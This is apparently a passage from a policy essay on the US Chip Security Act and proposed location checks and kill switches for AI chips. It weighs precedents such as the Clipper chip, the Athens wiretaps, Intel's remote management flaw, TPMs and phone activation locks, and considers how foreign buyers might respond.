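O'Grady, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, cites the Senate version of the original bill, which required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. He also cites a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that proposed having users report processing data to manufacturers. Neither would have created a kill switch immediately, but both show that policymakers were considering more than location tracking.

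Newer evidence supports this concern. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he planned a stricter bill for the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes an earlier proposal by a US lawmaker that combined location verification with boot restrictions, which would stop an unapproved chip from starting. Foster's plan would still need a majority in Congress. By contrast, the June 2026 amendment to the Act dropped workload verification and changes to chips' functions from the list of methods to study.

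Wiretapping law shows how a narrow requirement can grow. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which made telephone companies build their networks so that police could carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The law exempted "information services", but in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it, without new legislation, to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006.

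Supporters of the Chip Security Act rely on its rules of construction to prevent this. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the Act, told members of Congress that these rules ensure the required mechanisms do not affect how chips work. This claim goes further than the wording, which does not plainly forbid the Secretary of Commerce from requiring a kill switch. The U.S. House of Representatives amendment names kill switches and geofencing but not backdoors or spyware, which it covers through more general wording about undermining a chip's cybersecurity.

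Three less-discussed parts of the amendment also matter:

- *Other powers remain.* The rules of construction preserve the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could try to add a condition to an export licence under those powers, without using the Act's process for enhancements.
- *Court challenges would be difficult.* The amendment applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to the new rules. That section exempts export control decisions from the main law that companies use to challenge federal regulations. A company might still argue that the Secretary had exceeded the law or violated the Constitution, but it would have fewer ways to enforce the safeguards.
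- *Some records would be confidential.* The amendment also applies section 1761(h), which restricts public disclosure of export control information. This would help keep chip locations private, though it wouldn't stop a thief from stealing them.

A clear ban on remote disabling would protect owners better than the current wording. Supporters would lose little from such a ban if, as the Center for AI Safety says, they do not want a kill switch.

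### The Clipper chip

Both sides use the Clipper chip as evidence. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to encrypt phone calls while letting investigators with legal authority decrypt them. The Clinton administration announced the project in April 1993, hoping companies would build the chip into ordinary phones.

Each Clipper chip had its own key. The government planned to split a copy of each key between two agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. Two phones agreed on a temporary key at the start of each call. The chip sent an encrypted copy of the temporary key in a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Investigators who obtained both halves of the chip's own key could recover the temporary key from this field and listen to the call.

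The chip at the other end decrypted the call only if the field was valid. It checked this with a checksum, a short number calculated from other data to reveal changes. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that because the checksum had only 16 bits, a random field had a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing. A user could therefore find a field that the other chip would accept but that was useless to investigators.

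On the prototype Blaze tested, finding such a field took about 42 minutes on average. This was too slow for a phone call but fast enough for an email. At the same speed, matching a 32-bit checksum would have taken about five years. Modern digital signatures are much longer, so a smuggler could not realistically forge a ping reply by guessing.

Blaze's discovery let users keep Clipper's encryption while shutting the government out. It did not allow unauthorised access through the backdoor, as O'Grady says it did. The nearest equivalent in an AI chip is an owner who evades a location check, not an outsider who breaks in. In 1995 Yair Frankel and Moti Yung found another way around Clipper, which was to attach one device's access field to another device's messages. A smuggler who borrows a signature from a chip somewhere else would be doing something similar.

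Clipper failed commercially. O'Grady notes that only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and that political support disappeared. Blaze's discovery damaged confidence in the design, but a more basic objection was that many people did not want the government to hold keys to their private conversations. They could choose encryption that didn't give the government keys.

The Center for AI Safety is right that the most important difference between a ping and Clipper is that a ping cannot reveal a customer's data. A ping also needs no new hardware, so engineers could correct most mistakes with an update. The Center's claim that companies would control the entire process is less convincing, because the June amendment would let the Secretary verify a chip's location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate" and keep a record of its user.

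### Wiretaps and remote management

Phone companies' wiretapping systems are a better test of what happens when an official function stays in service for years. In *The Athens Affair* (2007), Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed how intruders used one to spy on the Greek government. Vodafone Greece's Ericsson telephone switches had software functions for lawful interception, but Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing and recording official wiretaps.

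The unused interception functions gave the intruders much of what they needed. They installed hidden software that ran these functions directly, so calls were copied without leaving the usual records. They targeted about 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis. The operation began around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics and continued until March 2005, after the software had interfered with the delivery of text messages. Vodafone could remove the software, but months of private conversations had already been copied.

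In 2024 investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked group, had broken into several American telephone companies. The FBI and CISA confirmed in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its agents the United States was watching.

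Public accounts of the intrusions describe attackers using known flaws in network equipment and stolen passwords. They do not show that the interception systems gave the attackers their first way in, so the evidence supports a more limited conclusion than that of CALEA's critics, who saw the intrusions as proof that such systems are dangerous. But the companies had built systems that held unusually sensitive information, and the attackers reached some of it. A national register of AI chips and their users would create a similar target, even if the location checks worked perfectly.

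Intel's Active Management Technology, a commercial feature that no government required, lets a company's technicians control a computer over the network even when the operating system has crashed or the machine is switched off. In May 2017 Intel disclosed a mistake in the login check that could let an attacker take control without the password. The flaw affected business computers made over about seven years, though an attacker could use it over the network only where the feature was active.

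Intel fixed its firmware, but computer manufacturers had to adapt the fix to their own models and owners had to install it. Old machines were the hardest to repair. The case is a useful precedent for remote disabling because the attacker gained access to a powerful function that already existed. It is less relevant to a ping, which has no remote control for an attacker to take over.

### Functions that people accepted

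A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security processor found in most modern PCs. It protects keys and can sign a record of the software that started the machine, much as an AI chip does in attestation. In the early 2000s, critics including the security engineer Ross Anderson and the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman warned that such technology would let companies control other people's computers. One of the TPM's main uses turned out to be protecting the keys that encrypt the owner's disk. Microsoft made TPMs mandatory for Windows 11 in 2021.

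Critics of the TPM were partly right, because some online games now refuse to run on computers that fail checks involving it. The TPM does not take over the computer, but a failed check gives companies a reason to refuse service. A reporting function on AI chips could have a similar effect, even without a kill switch, if cloud customers or software suppliers began to demand proof that a chip had passed its location check.

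TPMs have also had serious flaws. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University found that some Infineon security chips had generated weak keys. An attacker could calculate the secret part of a key from the public part, without touching the device. Breaking a common 2,048-bit key this way would have cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing, roughly the value of one smuggled AI chip. Breaking shorter keys would have cost less than $100. Infineon and computer makers issued firmware updates, but owners also had to replace the weak keys. A similar mistake in AI chips could let smugglers copy keys cheaply.

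Phone activation locks are a more awkward precedent for Nvidia because they are kill switches that many customers welcome. In 2013, Apple introduced a lock that prevents anyone from reactivating an erased iPhone without the owner's account details. In the following year, reported iPhone thefts fell by about 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, while smartphone thefts in London fell by half, according to officials in the three cities. Policing measures may also have contributed, but the size of the falls suggests the lock deterred some thieves. California later required similar protection on new smartphones.

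Attackers have abused this kind of function before. In 2014, criminals who had obtained people's Apple passwords locked phones, many of them in Australia, and demanded money to unlock them. Honest buyers of second-hand phones can also be locked out because the previous owner forgot to remove the lock. The damage from the 2014 attacks was limited because each account controlled only a few devices, whereas one licensing service for AI chips might control hundreds of thousands.

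Nvidia argues, with good reason, that phone locks are a poor model for a GPU kill switch because the user controls them. A phone's owner uses the lock against a thief, while a government would use a chip lock against the chip's buyer. The phone figures are good evidence that disabling stolen equipment can reduce theft, but they do not show that buyers will accept a lock that someone else controls.

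Shops have long accepted payment terminals that disable themselves after tampering, even though the shopkeeper may be the suspect. But Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson showed in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008) that they could tap two widely used terminals that had passed security evaluations. The tamper sensors protected the cryptographic keys but left exposed a connection that carried card details and PINs, so the researchers could collect these without setting off the sensors. Terminals also occasionally stop working without being attacked, for instance when a battery fails, and the shop then needs a replacement.

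### Which precedents fit which function?

The table compares the earlier systems with three functions that lawmakers might require in AI chips.

| Function | Does it expose content? | Can it act on the device? | Who holds the keys? | Can someone repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Yes, phone calls | No | Two government agencies, half each | Only by replacing the chip |
| Lawful interception | Yes, calls and messages | It copies calls but does not disable phones | The phone company controls access | Yes, by software update |
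| Intel remote management | Yes, an attacker could see the screen | Yes | The owner's technicians | Yes, but updates came through many manufacturers |
| Trusted platform module | Not by itself | No, but other software may refuse to run | The module | Often, by update and new keys |
| Phone activation lock | No | Yes | The phone's owner, through the maker's service | Usually, by software update |
| Payment terminal | It handles card details and PINs | Yes, it disables itself | The terminal and the payment company | Often only by replacement |
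| Signed ping | No | No | The chip; the verifier needs only the public number | Software yes, the built-in key no |
| Telemetry to a government | It can reveal what kind of work is running | No, if it only reports | The chip or the reporting program | Yes, by software update |
| Remote disabling | Not necessarily | Yes | Whoever signs commands or licences | Only partly, if it uses circuits on the chip |

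The trusted platform module is the closest match for ping-based checks. Both use a key kept inside the device to sign short statements, and neither gives the verifier access to the owner's files. The Infineon flaw shows that the danger is real, but it mainly made the signatures untrustworthy and did not by itself give attackers control of every machine with a module.

Clipper and a ping are similar mainly in how people could evade them. Clipper's backdoor worked because an outside party held copies of keys that could unlock private conversations. The verifier of a signed ping needs no secret keys, so a break-in at the landmark server would not reveal any. Lawful interception is also a poor comparison for the ping itself, but it is a good warning about the register that would accompany the ping.

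Remote disabling most resembles the phone lock and Intel's remote management. The phone lock shows why the idea appeals to enforcement officials, and the Intel flaw shows what an attacker could gain. A chip licensing system would combine the more dangerous features of both, because it would control valuable machines and someone other than the owner would hold the keys.

These cases are better evidence of the kind of harm to expect from reporting functions than of how often they fail. We can't estimate a failure rate from them because people remember Clipper and the Greek wiretaps for going badly wrong, while systems that work without trouble attract little attention. When a function could read content or control a device, attackers gained those abilities too, whereas a broken key in a function that only signed statements usually led to false statements.

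### Do foreign buyers stay away?

Critics warn that foreign customers would avoid American chips with compulsory reporting functions. China's purchasing decisions are hard to interpret as evidence of this. In August 2025, soon after the summons, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The regulator's security concerns could explain this, but so could China's policy of supporting its own chip makers.

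Low H20 sales are weak evidence of distrust because the US government had not completed its side of the deal. President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell the chip if it gave the government 15% of the revenue. The Information reported, citing Nvidia's securities filings, that the company had sold none under this arrangement because the government had not published the necessary regulation.

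China's later decisions suggest that the alleged backdoor was not the deciding factor in whether to allow purchases of Nvidia's chips. In January 2026, six months after the summons, Beijing allowed three of China's largest technology companies to buy the H200, a more powerful chip of the same generation as the H20, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Chinese officials may not have believed the accusation against Nvidia, or may have decided that they needed the computing power enough to accept the risk.

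Around the same time, Nikkei reported that China was preparing to limit purchases of foreign AI chips, according to a post in *NVIDIA*, an investors' forum thread. Buyers would have to justify their orders, and demand from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance remained strong. The stated aim was to help domestic chip makers, so a sharp fall in Chinese orders would not necessarily mean customers feared tracking. The December 2026 defence bill could make the question irrelevant for newer chips. It would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld.

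Governments have rejected foreign technology because of what another government might learn from it. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance, Germany announced that it would end a government contract with the American telephone company Verizon. In early 2025 the United States effectively banned most Chinese carmakers from its passenger vehicle market, citing the risk that sensitive driver data would reach China. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill containing the chip-tracking requirements would also keep Chinese vehicles out until at least 2042.

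The United States bans some foreign products partly over data collection, so American lawmakers can hardly assume that foreign buyers will ignore a reporting function. But a company that needs the fastest AI chips has fewer alternatives than Germany, which could choose other telephone companies, or American drivers, who can buy cars from many countries. Data collected from drivers could also include much more personal information than a yes-or-no answer about where a chip is.

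A chip mandate would most affect buyers in permitted countries, such as cloud companies in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia. No such mandate has taken effect, so their purchases don't yet show how they would react. Customers had connected more than 100,000 GPUs to Fleet Intelligence by November 2026, which suggests that many accept monitoring by a manufacturer. They may be less willing to accept a system whose results can go to the US government.

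The Center for AI Safety argues that location checks could increase sales. Without them, it says, the United States must either block exports to countries where smuggling is common or let the smuggling continue. The June amendment gives this argument some support by telling the Secretary to recommend any changes to export controls that would allow more flexibility for chips with security mechanisms. A buyer in Malaysia might accept location checks in exchange for quicker approval or a larger order. But these changes would only be recommendations, so buyers could face the checks long before they gained anything from them.

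Privacy laws could also affect foreign buyers' decisions. The amendment requires the Secretary to explain how the rules would work in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad. Some of these countries might accept a local landmark server that sent only a yes-or-no result to the United States, but a central American record of every chip and its current user would be harder for them to accept.
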